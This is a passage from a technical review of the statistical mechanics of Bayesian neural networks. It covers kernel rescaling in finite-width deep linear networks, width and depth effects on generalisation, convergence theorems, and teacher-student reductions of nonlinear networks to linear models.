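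They also call the evidence-maximising posterior optimal for extrapolation, but it does not necessarily have the lowest test error. Let the inputs be standard Gaussian vectors, the target linear and free of noise with power A, and P = N₀/2. Then ν = A, the squared bias is A/2 and the variance is Q/2:

| λ = LP/N | Q, A = 4 | Expected error, A = 4 | Q, A = ¼ | Expected error, A = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
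| 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 2.62 | 0.930 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 3.11 | 0.570 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 3.78 | 0.286 | 0.268 |
| ∞ | 4 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Greater depth lowers the expected error of a posterior draw when the prior scale is too large and raises it when the scale is too small. The evidence improves in both cases because it is higher when the spread matches the size of the actual errors. In the last row, the variance equals the squared bias, so the uncertainty is correctly calibrated. Averaging the predictions of many draws removes the differences between rows because every row has the same mean.

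Depth and data contribute equally to determining Q, through the product LP, but only additional examples improve the mean prediction. Depth affects the predictions only through one scale, so there are simpler ways to obtain its benefit. For example, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan point to a concurrent proposal to put a prior on the readout variance of an infinitely wide network, which introduces a random scale directly.

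Hanin and Zlokapa (2024), in *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, examined whether LP/N plays the same role in slightly nonlinear networks. They used φ(t) = t + ψt³/(3L), which makes each layer nearly linear while the nonlinearity of the whole network stays of order 1. Their calculation is non-rigorous, works to first order in 1/N and assumes P < N₀. When N is much larger than L and P, the network is again a kernel method, with a kernel that depends on ψ. For a broad class of data models, the first correction at zero temperature is of order LP/N, but it reweights each input according to its overlap with the data covariance, so even a weak nonlinearity can change more than the kernel's scale.

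## Linear networks when width and data grow together

For a deep linear network with one output, the exact posterior is a mixture of Gaussian processes with kernels QK, and computing it means integrating over L numbers. When P, N and N₀ grow together at fixed ratios, this integral concentrates on a single value of Q, which solves a simple equation. *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Li and Sompolinsky, 2020) derived the equation before the exact finite-width formulas existed, by integrating out the weights one layer at a time. The paper calls this method back-propagating kernel renormalisation because it runs from the output back to the input and rescales a kernel at each step.

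### Integrating out the layers

The readout comes first. Given the hidden weights, the training outputs are Gaussian with covariance C_L, the empirical kernel of the top hidden layer. Integrating over the readout weights therefore gives the Gaussian-process partition function with C_L in place of K. At T = 0, the hidden weights W are left with the energy

H_L(W) = |W|²/2σ² + ½ yᵀC_L⁻¹y + ½ ln det C_L,

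where |W|² is the sum of all squared hidden weights. The second term is large when the readout needs large weights to produce the labels from the top layer.

The next step is to integrate over W_L, the weights into the top hidden layer. The inverse of C_L makes this hard, but a Fourier transform over P auxiliary variables t removes it:

exp(−½ yᵀC_L⁻¹y − ½ ln det C_L) ∝ ∫ dt exp(i t·y − ½ tᵀC_L t).

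C_L is a sum over N units, which are independent given the layer below. The average over W_L is therefore a product of N identical Gaussian integrals,

E[exp(−½ tᵀC_L t)] = (1 + σ² tᵀC_(L−1)t / N)^(−N/2).

The right-hand side equals the average of exp(−½ q σ² tᵀC_(L−1)t) over a chi-squared variable q with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. Integrating over t then gives the energy of the remaining weights W′,

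H_(L−1) = |W′|²/2σ² + ½ yᵀ(qσ²C_(L−1))⁻¹y + ½ ln det(qσ²C_(L−1)) + (N/2)(q − ln q).

The first three terms have the same form as before. The kernel is now σ²C_(L−1), which is what C_L would be at infinite width, multiplied by q. The last term is the cost of moving q away from 1. (Li and Sompolinsky introduce the scale as an auxiliary variable u, which equals σ²q.)

Because the form has not changed, the same step works for the next layer and for every layer below it. Each one adds a factor q_ℓ and another cost term. Once no weights remain, the energy is

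H₀ = ½ yᵀ(QK)⁻¹y + ½ ln det(QK) + (N/2) Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ − ln q_ℓ),  Q = q₁q₂ ⋯ q_L.

### The equation for q

The label terms in H₀ are of order P and the cost terms are of order N. When P and N grow in proportion, neither dominates, and the integral over the q_ℓ concentrates at the minimum of H₀. Setting the derivative with respect to ln q_ℓ to zero gives

N(1 − q_ℓ) = P(1 − r/Q),  r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P.

The right-hand side is the same for every layer, so with equal widths all the q_ℓ have the same value q. Then Q = q^L and

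1 − q = α(1 − r/q^L).

The equation has exactly one positive solution, and Q always lies between 1, its infinite-width value, and r, the scale that the labels suggest. At α = 0 the solution is q = 1. For one hidden layer the equation is quadratic:

Q = ½[1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αr)].

At α = 0.5 this gives 0.65, 1 and 1.28 for r = 0.2, 1 and 2. The table also includes deeper networks with the same load and σ² = 1, so that r does not depend on depth.

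| Hidden layers L | Q for r = 0.2 | Q for r = 1 | Q for r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 1 | 1.88 |
| L → ∞ | 0.20 | 1 | 2.00 |

Adding the test input as an extra point in the same calculation gives the predictions. As in the exact formulas, the mean is k₀ᵀK⁻¹y, and the variance is Q times its infinite-width value s²(x₀).

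In their Les Houches lecture notes, Behrens, Mainali and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of deep learning*, interpret the order parameter as the mean squared readout weight, which in the present notation is σ²q. For α below 1 this explains the equation, which one can rearrange as

q = (1 − α) + α r/Q.

Fitting P labels constrains P of the N directions in the space of readout weights. The other N − P directions keep their prior variance and contribute 1 − α. The constrained directions contribute αr/Q, which depends on how large the readout weights must be to fit the labels.

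### Conditions and accuracy

The result has the same conditions as the exact mixture (linear units, Gaussian weights, squared loss and one output), plus a fixed number of layers and, at zero temperature, P < N₀. Li and Sompolinsky assume nothing about the distribution of the inputs or labels, and they describe the result as exact in the proportional limit.

Bassetti and colleagues checked that the exact finite-width integral has the same saddle-point equations. They add that the data-dependent part of the exponent must grow in proportion to P, which holds at zero temperature if r tends to a positive constant. The saddle-point step is then an ordinary application of Laplace's method, because the number of integration variables stays at L.

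The equation is fairly accurate even for tiny networks. With one training example and one hidden layer of two units, the load is 0.5. For labels of 0.1, 1 and 3, the exact posterior averages of Q from the previous section are 0.571, 1.207 and 2.621. The equation gives 0.510, 1 and 2.386, which are 9% to 17% too low. At the same load with N = 200, P = 100 and r = 1, the exact average is 1.002 and the equation again gives 1.

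### When a wider network generalises better

The squared bias does not depend on width, depth or σ, so they affect the expected error of a posterior draw only through the variance. For fixed data, depth and σ, the variance is proportional to Q. As the network narrows and α grows, Q moves monotonically from 1 towards r. The expected error therefore decreases with width if r is above 1 and increases with width if r is below 1.

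The condition depends on the prior through r = ν/σ^(2(L+1)), where ν, the value of r at σ = 1, depends only on the data. On a diagram with σ² on one axis and ν on the other, the two regimes meet along the curve

ν = σ^(2(L+1)).

This prior variance also maximises the evidence for a given ν. On the curve, r = 1 and width has no effect. Below the curve, the prior allows larger outputs than fitting the labels requires, and a smaller Q corrects this in a narrow network.

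Widening a network adds parameters, and all the networks compared here fit their training data exactly. The region above the curve is therefore a solvable case in which adding parameters to an overparametrised model reduces its test error.

### When a deeper network generalises better

Adding layers at fixed σ also changes the infinite-width kernel K = σ^(2L)K₀, so the relevant quantity is G = σ^(2L)Q, the variance relative to a network with no hidden layers. In terms of G, the equation for q reads

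1 − G^(1/L)/σ² = α(1 − ν/(σ²G)).

If G stays finite as L grows, G^(1/L) tends to 1, and solving for G gives

G → αν / (1 − (1 − α)σ²).

This is possible only when (1 − α)σ² < 1. Otherwise G^(1/L) tends to (1 − α)σ², and the variance grows exponentially with depth. Li and Sompolinsky find that the error always changes monotonically with depth, so comparing the limit with G = 1, the value without hidden layers, gives three regimes:

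- If (1 − α)σ² + αν < 1, depth lowers the error towards a finite limit.
- If this sum exceeds 1 but (1 − α)σ² < 1, depth raises the error towards a finite limit.
- If (1 − α)σ² > 1, depth raises the error without bound.

Li and Sompolinsky simulated one case of each, using 100 training inputs with 200 Gaussian components. Their labels came from a noisy linear function of the input, and the table uses the average ν for that choice:

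| α | σ² | ν | (1 − α)σ² | (1 − α)σ² + αν | G as L → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.33 | 4.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 0.83 | 1.09 | 1.43 | infinite |

The infinite-width theory predicts G = σ^(2L), which diverges in all three cases. In the first row, it also gets the direction of the effect wrong. The last two rows differ only in width (200 versus 250 units per layer).

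At infinite width, the variance in a deep linear network vanishes or explodes as layers are added unless σ² is exactly 1. At finite load, the variance settles at a finite value for a range of σ². This range widens as α grows, and for α ≥ 1 it includes every σ².

### Networks narrower than the dataset

When α is above 1, the top layer has fewer units than there are training examples. If the hidden weights are random and only the readout is trained, the network cannot fit generic labels, because the activations of the N hidden units span only N of the P dimensions of the label vector y. The network can still fit the labels by changing its hidden weights so that y lies in this span.

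The empirical kernels C_ℓ now have no inverse, and the intermediate steps of the derivation need a different equation at zero temperature. But the final equation for q does not change, because it requires only the inverse of K. Both q and the test error therefore vary smoothly with α through α = 1.

The difference between wide and narrow networks shows up when the prior is very broad. As σ² → ∞ with ν fixed, the variance grows without limit for α < 1, because the N − P free directions of the readout keep the prior's scale. For α > 1 there are no free directions, and

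σ^(2(L+1)) Q → αν/(α − 1).

At α = 2 this limit is 2ν. The labels and the load alone then set the size of the network's fluctuations.

### Learning curves near P = N₀

Adding training examples changes α, r and K together, so the shape of the learning curve depends on the data. Li and Sompolinsky analyse the case near P = N₀ for Gaussian inputs and noisy linear labels. As P approaches N₀ from below, fitting the noise requires ever larger weights, and both r and the squared bias diverge as 1/(1 − P/N₀). Q also diverges, but s²(x₀) shrinks faster, so their product vanishes as (1 − P/N₀)^(1/(L+1)). The peak in the learning curve comes entirely from the bias at fixed data, which is the same as in linear regression.

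When P exceeds N₀, all weight settings that minimise the training loss give the same function, the least-squares solution. The posterior variance is then zero and the hidden layers make no difference. The test error can therefore peak as P varies, but not as width varies.

### Positive temperature

At T > 0 the derivation goes through with TI added to the rescaled kernel, and the equation for q becomes

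1 − q = (1/N) [Tr (QK + TI)⁻¹QK − yᵀ(QK + TI)⁻²QK y].

The right-hand side reduces to α(1 − r/Q) as T → 0. The mean prediction is now

m(x₀) = k₀ᵀ(K + (T/Q)I)⁻¹y,

which is kernel ridge regression with ridge T/Q. With Q = 0.65, for example, the ridge is about 1.5 times its infinite-width value.

A positive temperature also removes the divergence at P = N₀. In Li and Sompolinsky's example with random binary labels, N₀ = 400 and N = 800, the error was lowest at zero temperature for P = 40 and 100, and at a positive temperature for P = 300, 350 and 400. Depth can weaken the effect of temperature, because when (1 − α)σ² > 1 the rescaled kernel grows exponentially with the number of layers and any fixed temperature eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

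### Why the hidden kernels barely change

The labels change the output variance at leading order, yet in the exact formula for the first layer they change each entry of the average kernel only by about 1/N. To see why, and to extend the result to every layer, pass the readout vector back through the network:

v_L = a,  v_(ℓ−1) = W_ℓᵀv_ℓ/√N.

The output is then f = v_ℓ·h_ℓ/√N for every layer ℓ, so only the component of h_ℓ along v_ℓ matters to it. Choose axes for layer ℓ so that one of them points along v_ℓ. The weights into the other N − 1 axes never affect the output, and they keep their prior distribution exactly. Along v_ℓ, the activity on the training inputs has to equal √N y/|v_ℓ|, because the network fits the labels. Adding the two contributions, with the layer below held fixed, gives

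⟨C_ℓ⟩ = σ²(1 − 1/N) C_(ℓ−1) + σ² yyᵀ/|v_ℓ|².

The squared length |v_ℓ|² is N(σ²q)^(L−ℓ+1) to leading order, so the label term is of order 1/N. Adding up the terms from layer 1 to layer ℓ gives the result of Li and Sompolinsky, which for σ² = 1 reads

⟨C_ℓ⟩ = (1 − 1/N)^ℓ K₀ + (1 + q + ⋯ + q^(ℓ−1)) yyᵀ/(NQ).

The output variance changes more because the output depends on the one affected direction in every layer. The readout vector's squared length is q times its prior value, and each hidden weight matrix above the first multiplies the squared length along the affected direction by another factor of q, for a total factor of q^L. The expected sum of squared weights changes by σ²N(q − 1) in each layer. This is a change of order 1 per weight for the N readout weights, but only of order 1/N per weight for the N² weights between two hidden layers.

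In a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, 100 training examples with labels ±1, and r = 0.2, the label term adds or subtracts 0.010 in each entry of the first layer's kernel and 0.017 in each entry of the second's. These changes are small compared with the diagonal entries, which are about 1 for typical normalised inputs, but along y they add 1.0 and 1.7 to the quadratic forms of the two kernels.

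Other averages do change at leading order, even without any learning. The average inverse kernel is

⟨C_ℓ⁻¹⟩ ≈ K₀⁻¹/(σ²(1 − α))^ℓ,

so at α = 0.5 it is twice its infinite-width value after one layer and four times after two. Behrens and colleagues separate two departures from the infinite-width theory. One is the random fluctuation of the kernels, which is present even when the hidden weights are untrained and which causes these factors. The other is the effect of training on the hidden weights.

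### Simulations of linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky sampled the posterior with Langevin dynamics, usually at T = 0.001, and compared the squared bias, the variance and the order parameter with the theory. Their training inputs were random Gaussian vectors, and they imitated clustered data by adding a little noise to these vectors to make the test inputs.

The width experiments used one hidden layer, 300 examples and 1,000 input dimensions. The theory predicts that wider networks do better when σ = 0.5 (r is about 16) and worse when σ = 1.3 (r is about 0.36). The simulations followed both predicted curves, and the squared bias stayed constant as the width changed. The three depth experiments in the table above also showed the predicted decrease, saturation and divergence.

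In another experiment, they used a hidden layer of 200 units and varied P past N₀ = 500, a range that includes loads above 1. The simulated error peaked at P = 500, and the variance vanished beyond the peak. They drew the theoretical curves for this experiment at T = 0.001 because, near the peak, even this low a temperature gives noticeably different results from zero temperature.

The label term in the hidden kernels is harder to see. Its size relative to the rest of the kernel scales as σ^(−2ℓ)/N for small σ, so Li and Sompolinsky chose σ = 0.1 and lowered the temperature to 0.0001. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and six outputs on 100 MNIST images that had passed through a fixed random nonlinear transformation. With six outputs, the correction is a weighted combination of label products. The measured corrections had the predicted block structure and grew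 stronger from layer to layer.

These experiments test the formulas for the posterior, but ordinary training may reach different solutions, because the result of gradient descent depends on the initial weights, while Langevin dynamics eventually becomes independent of them. Li and Sompolinsky report qualitatively similar behavior for gradient descent with early stopping, where the error rises with width if the initial weights are large and falls if they are small. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that self-consistent equations for order parameters describe feature learning only implicitly, and instead examines the features that gradient descent produces in linear networks with mean-field scaling.

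### Averaging over random data

The equation for q applies to one dataset and needs its value of r. Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan (2022), in *Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression*, averaged over datasets with the replica method instead. Their inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the labels are

y = w*·x/√N₀ + noise,

with |w*|² = N₀ and noise variance s_n². The result is a learning curve that depends only on the sizes P, N, N₀ and L, the prior variance and the noise.

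For such data the fixed-dataset formula leads to the same curve. Write α₀ = P/N₀ and c = σ^(2(L+1)), the prior variance of the output for a typical input. When the sizes are large, ν approaches 1 + s_n²/(1 − α₀) for almost every dataset, and for α₀ < 1

excess error = (1 − α₀)(1 + cQ) + s_n² α₀/(1 − α₀),  with r = ν/c.

The term containing cQ is the posterior variance, and the rest is the squared bias. When there is no noise and c = 1, r is 1 and the error is 2(1 − α₀) for every width and depth. With noise, r rises as P approaches N₀, so whether wider networks do better can depend on P. For example, with c = 2 and s_n² = 0.5, narrower networks do better when P is below N₀/2, and wider ones do better when P is above it.

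The replica calculation assumes replica symmetry. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption could fail in a deep network, where the log-posterior is not concave. They checked the calculation against simulations and replica-free calculations, and their result agreed with Li and Sompolinsky's fixed-dataset equation, which does not use replicas. That equation is more general because it applies to any inputs and labels, but the averaged formula gives a learning curve without any data.

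Their main purpose was to separate the effect of learning features from the other effects of finite width. They therefore also solved the random-feature version of the same network, which trains only the readout. For α < 1 and α₀ < 1, with equal widths and no noise, its error is

(1 − α₀) [1 + c(1 − α)^L + Lα/(1 − α)].

The last term comes from the randomness of the frozen features, and it diverges at N = P. The trained network has no such peak because it can adjust its hidden weights. The next table compares the two for one hidden layer, no noise, α₀ = 0.5 and c = 4:

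| α = P/N | All layers trained | Random hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.55 | 5.20 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.50 |

The trained network keeps improving as it narrows, since r is 0.25. Among random-feature networks wide enough to fit the data, the one with N = 2P performs best here. In general, random-feature networks can have an optimal intermediate width, whereas a trained network performs best when it is either as wide or as narrow as possible.

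For wide networks, both formulas have the same first correction to the infinite-width error,

Lα[(1 − α₀)(1 − c) + s_n²].

An expansion to first order in 1/N therefore cannot distinguish learned features from random ones in this model, so an improvement at that order is not evidence that feature learning helps. In the example above, going from infinite width to α = 0.1 lowers the error by 0.146 when all layers are trained and by 0.144 when the hidden layer is random.

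## Theorems for nonlinear networks

The kernel-rescaling formula, which replaces the NNGP kernel K with QK, is exact in the proportional limit for linear networks with one output, but for nonlinear networks it relies on an ansatz. Several other results have proofs, but each restricts the number of examples, the source of the labels or the strength of the nonlinearity.

### The posterior at infinite width

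The central limit theorem for wide networks describes the prior over functions. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, proved that for a fixed training set, the exact posterior over functions converges to the Gaussian-process posterior as width grows. The theorem assumes that the prior over functions converges. It also assumes that the likelihood (the probability of the labels given the network's outputs) is a bounded, continuous function of the training outputs that does not change with width and has a positive average under the limiting prior.

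The idea of the proof is simple. The posterior average of a bounded continuous function h is

E[hℓ] / E[ℓ],

where both expectations are over the prior. Since hℓ and ℓ are bounded and continuous, both expectations converge to their Gaussian-process values, and so does the ratio.

At positive temperature, ℓ = exp(−ℒ/T) meets these conditions. The softmax likelihood used in classification does too, although the limiting posterior is then not Gaussian. The theorem does not cover zero temperature, because the likelihood is no longer a bounded function. Predictive means and variances are averages of unbounded functions, so their convergence also requires the prior average of |h| to converge.

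*Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) shows that when the weights are dependent, the infinite-width posterior can be a mixture of Gaussians rather than a single Gaussian process. The labels reweight the mixture's covariance matrices, much as they reweight Q in a finite linear network.

Hron and colleagues checked their theorem by rejection sampling, which draws networks from the prior and keeps each one with probability ℓ. This samples the posterior exactly but is practical only for very small datasets. At each width, they drew two million networks with three hidden layers and a one-dimensional input. At width 1,000 they kept 8,596 networks, and the mean and variance of their outputs were indistinguishable from the NNGP prediction and clearly different from the NTK prediction.

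### Rates of convergence

Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, bound the distance between the distribution of a random network's outputs and its Gaussian limit. They prove that, for fixed depth and a fixed set of inputs, the total variation distance is at most a constant divided by the width N. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The bound requires an invertible kernel matrix at every layer. For a continuous, non-polynomial activation with biases, distinct inputs are enough to ensure this. Without biases, no two inputs may be proportional.

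The error is of order 1/N even though the entries of the empirical kernel C fluctuate by about 1/√N. Given C, the outputs are Gaussian, and the deviation of C from the NNGP kernel averages to almost zero. Its first-order effect therefore cancels, leaving a second-order effect of about 1/N. The relative excess kurtosis of linear networks, about 2L/N, is also of this order, and a known lower bound shows that the rate cannot be improved in general.

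Celli and Peccati extend the bound to the posterior, but conditioning on labels can amplify the error. By an elementary estimate, if two priors differ by δ in total variation and the likelihood ℓ never exceeds 1, their posteriors can differ by up to 2δ/E[ℓ]. In the rejection-sampling experiment, E[ℓ] is the acceptance rate, which is 0.0043 at width 1,000, so this estimate allows a posterior error 465 times the prior error. The acceptance rate typically falls exponentially with P, so the estimate quickly becomes useless for larger datasets.

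The constants in the prior bounds also depend on the inputs. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, studied this dependence for Basteri and Trevisan's earlier bound in networks with one hidden layer. Under a condition on the kernel's effective rank, which they verify for polynomial activations, the bound is at most of order √(P/N). It is informative only if the width N grows faster than the number of inputs P, so it gives no guarantee in the proportional limit. The error per input is of order 1/√N for any number of inputs, but this does not show whether the Gaussian approximation holds for the posterior, which depends on the whole kernel matrix.

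Depth weakens the guarantees further. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a bound with explicit constants for Lipschitz activations and weights that need not be Gaussian. The bound still vanishes as the width N grows if the depth L grows no faster than (log₂ N)^(1/3). Up to a constant, this is only 2.2 for N = 1,000 and 2.7 for N = 1,000,000. The restriction comes largely from the generality of the method. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and a single input, Celli obtains a bound of order L/N for suitable weight variances.

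For networks trained by gradient descent, *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the distance between a network with one hidden layer and its Gaussian approximation at any training time. The bound decreases as a power of the width.

### Labels from a random teacher

Theorems in which P grows with N need stronger assumptions about the data. In a teacher-student setting, the labels come from a random network called the teacher. The student has the same architecture, and its posterior is computed using the true distribution of the teacher's weights and the true noise level. The student's posterior mean prediction achieves the Bayes-optimal error, which is the lowest expected squared error any method can achieve with the same data.

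In this setting, the teacher's weights given the data have the same distribution as a draw from the student's posterior, a symmetry called the Nishimori identity. Averaged over datasets, the student's weights therefore have the same Gaussian statistics as the teacher's, which makes them much easier to analyse than weights trained on arbitrary labels.

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, used this symmetry to prove that deep networks reduce to linear models in the proportional limit. They assume standard Gaussian inputs and weights, a fixed number of layers, and an odd activation φ with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes ReLU. Set v₀ = 1, and for a standard Gaussian variable z define

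v_ℓ = E[φ(√v_(ℓ−1) z)²],  ρ_ℓ = E[φ′(√v_(ℓ−1) z)],  ε_ℓ = v_ℓ − ρ_ℓ² v_(ℓ−1).

Here v_ℓ is the mean squared activation in layer ℓ, ρ_ℓ is the slope of the best linear fit to φ, and ε_ℓ is the mean squared error of that fit. The theorem replaces the top layer with its linear fit plus independent noise of variance ε_L. Repeating this for every layer gives an equivalent linear teacher,

y = η θ·x/√N₀ + √γ ξ + label noise,  η = ρ₁ρ₂ ⋯ ρ_L,  γ = v_L − η²,

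where θ has independent standard Gaussian components and ξ is new Gaussian noise for every example. This extends the Gaussian equivalence of random-feature models to networks that train all their weights.

For the sigmoid-shaped error function, φ = erf, the integrals have closed forms:

| Hidden layers | Variance of the target | Linear part η² | Noise γ | Linear share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.424 | 0.040 | 91% |
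| 2 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.040 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.217 | 0.038 | 85% |

The learning curve then follows from the equal-eigenvalue formula for kernel regression, with N₀ modes and a ridge equal to the noise-to-signal ratio γ/η². With one hidden layer and negligible label noise, the Bayes-optimal error is 33% of the target's variance at P = N₀, 16% at P = 2N₀ and 9.6% at P = 10N₀. The error levels off at 8.6%, the share of the variance due to the target's nonlinear part. The curve does not depend on the network's width.

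### The proof and its error bound

The proof connects the two models through a family of inference problems with a parameter t between 0 and 1. In each problem, the signal behind the labels is

√(1−t) × (output with L layers) + √t × (linear replacement of the top layer, plus noise).

Camilli and colleagues show that the derivative of the average of ln Z/P with respect to t tends to zero. This average determines the mutual information between the weights and the data, which in turn determines the Bayes-optimal error.

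The Nishimori identity removes the terms that come from the student. The remaining terms compare φ with its linear fit. Those for a single input cancel up to small fluctuations because of the choice of ε_L. The roughly P² terms for pairs of different inputs are small because the activations of two random inputs are nearly orthogonal in every layer, with a normalised overlap of order 1/√N. The argument also requires ln Z/P to be nearly the same for all typical datasets, and Camilli and colleagues prove that its variance is at most of order 1/P + 1/N when the widths are proportional.

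Let N_min be the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths. Removing a layer changes the mutual information per example by at most a constant times

(1 + √(P/N_min) + P/N_min) / √N_min.

For P = N_min = 10,000 this expression is 0.03. It tends to zero whenever P grows more slowly than N_min^(3/2), so the reduction holds somewhat beyond the proportional limit. The difference between the two models' Bayes-optimal errors also tends to zero, but the theorem gives no rate.

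Each removed layer adds an error of this order. If all the constants were equal, the total error would grow linearly with L. But the proof involves norms of products of up to L weight matrices, so the constants may also grow with L, making the total grow faster than linearly. The stated bound does not show how the constants depend on L, so it gives no guarantee when depth increases with width.

### The earlier replica prediction

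Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, had already predicted this result with the replica method. They conjectured that the outputs of several posterior draws on a random input are jointly Gaussian, and that no hidden unit of the student aligns with a particular unit of the teacher. The Nishimori identity makes the first conjecture plausible, since Gaussian equivalence had already been proved for networks with one hidden layer and random weights.

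The theorem by Camilli and colleagues confirms the replica prediction of the error for inputs with equal variance in every direction. The prediction also covers Gaussian inputs with a general covariance and classification labels given by the sign of the teacher's output. The theorem excludes these labels because it requires a smooth readout function.

Cui and colleagues also predicted that ridge regression on the raw inputs achieves the Bayes-optimal error if the ridge equals the noise-to-signal ratio of the equivalent teacher. Kernel regression can achieve it too, but the best explicit ridge is smaller because the nonlinear part of the kernel already acts as a ridge. The best explicit ridge can even be negative, and was about −0.24 in one example with a tanh teacher.

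The simulations used 500 input dimensions and teachers with one or two hidden layers of 700 tanh units. Ridge regression followed the predicted Bayes-optimal curve, and networks with 1,500 units per layer, trained by gradient descent with weight decay, did no better. The theorem does not establish this result for ridge regression, because it compares two Bayes-optimal learners, each trained on labels from its own teacher, and does not cover a linear model trained on the deep teacher's labels.

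### Why the reduction does not prove kernel rescaling

The kernel-rescaling formula takes an arbitrary set of inputs and labels and predicts Q. A teacher with the same architecture and prior as the student is a special case in which the formula predicts no rescaling. To see this, consider one hidden layer without label noise. Averaged over random teachers, the matrix yyᵀ is exactly the NNGP kernel K, so

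r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P has the average Tr(K⁻¹K)/P = 1.

When r = 1, the equation for Q has the solution Q = 1 at every load. A theory with the wrong dependence on r could make the same prediction, so agreement at r = 1 is weak evidence for the formula.

Real labels need not resemble draws from the prior, and r can be far from 1. The Nishimori identity then fails, which invalidates a step that the proof by Camilli and colleagues uses throughout. Images are also far from orthogonal, and many experiments use ReLU. Finally, the theorem concerns averages and typical datasets from the teacher model, whereas the rescaling formula is meant to hold for one given dataset. The Wishart identity proves the formula for arbitrary labels in linear networks, but nonlinear networks have no equivalent identity.

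### Shaped networks

A different approach allows more general data but makes each layer almost linear. Very deep networks with a fixed nonlinearity behave badly even before training. With tanh units and weights of variance 1, signals shrink at every layer because |tanh h| < |h|, while in ReLU networks all inputs become nearly indistinguishable. Shaping avoids this by replacing φ(h) with

φ_c(h) = c φ(h/c),  where φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) = 1,

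and letting the constant c grow with the width. For φ = tanh, N = 1,000 and c = √N, an input of 1 produces an output of 0.9997. Over a number of layers proportional to N, such small deviations add up to an effect of order 1.

The activation used by Hanin and Zlokapa, φ(t) = t + ψt³/(3L), is simple enough to show what happens to the kernel. With σ² = 1, and up to terms of order 1/L², one step of the NNGP recursion is

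K_ℓ(x, x′) = K_(ℓ−1)(x, x′) [1 + ψ(K_(ℓ−1)(x, x) + K_(ℓ−1)(x′, x′))/L].

After L steps this gives

K_L(x, x′) = K₀(x, x′) / √[(1 − 2ψK₀(x, x))(1 − 2ψK₀(x′, x′))].

This is a linear kernel applied to inputs rescaled according to their length. For ψ = −1, an input of squared length 4N₀ is twice as long as one of squared length N₀ before rescaling, but only 1.15 times as long afterward. If all inputs have the same length, the infinite-width kernel is proportional to that of a linear network.

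Hanin and Zlokapa also found that, for independently drawn inputs, the finite-width correction at first order in 1/N is the same as for a deep linear network acting on the rescaled inputs if and only if the effective dimension (Σν_i)²/Σν_i² of those inputs grows without limit. They conjecture that this criterion holds at every order.

Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, provide a rigorous basis for such calculations, covering both smooth activations and leaky ReLU. They follow the P × P empirical kernel C from one layer to the next. Each kernel depends on the previous one and on new random weights, so the sequence is a Markov chain, and its steps are small when N is large. With P and L/N fixed and c proportional to √N, the chain converges to the stochastic differential equation

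dC = D(C) dt + C^(1/2) dB C^(1/2),

where t is the layer number divided by N, B is a symmetric matrix of Brownian motions and D depends on the nonlinearity. Hanin and Jiang prove that, at any positive temperature, the network's partition function converges to the one calculated from this equation, including the source term that generates test predictions.

For a linear network, D is zero, and the quadratic form uᵀCu follows a geometric Brownian motion for any fixed vector u. After L layers, the change in ln(uᵀCu) has the same Gaussian distribution as ln Q in the exact linear theory.

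With a nonlinearity, the equation generally has no closed-form solution, so Hanin and Jiang expand it for small LP/N. At first order, they recover the earlier physics result that the posterior is that of a kernel method whose kernel depends on the data. They also derive a criterion for identifying datasets on which deeper networks have higher evidence. For a network with 10 hidden layers of 1,000 units, LP/N is 0.1 with 10 examples but 5 with 500, so the first-order result applies only to small datasets for a network of this size.

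The theorem also takes width and depth to infinity first, with P fixed, and only then lets P grow. Hanin and Jiang expect the order not to matter but have not proved it. They require P < N₀, and for large P the eigenvalues of K₀ must stay within fixed positive bounds. Raw images usually violate this last condition because a few directions account for much of their variance.

### When the number of examples grows like the square of the width

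If N is proportional to N₀, a network has on the order of N² weights, so about N² examples should be enough to determine the teacher. Cui and colleagues studied this regime numerically, using a teacher with 30 inputs and 20 hidden units. A student with 30 hidden units, trained with Adam, reached a squared error of about 10⁻⁵, roughly a thousand times smaller than that of kernel regression.

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, developed a non-rigorous replica theory of this regime. The order parameters now include the overlaps between the student's and teacher's hidden weights. With enough data, the student specialises, meaning that its hidden units align with individual teacher units. According to the theory, this is how an optimally trained network outperforms the best kernel. In deeper networks, each layer has its own transition, starting with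 the first, and units within a layer specialise at different amounts of data. Quadratic activations are an exception, because their rotational symmetry prevents the student from identifying individual units.

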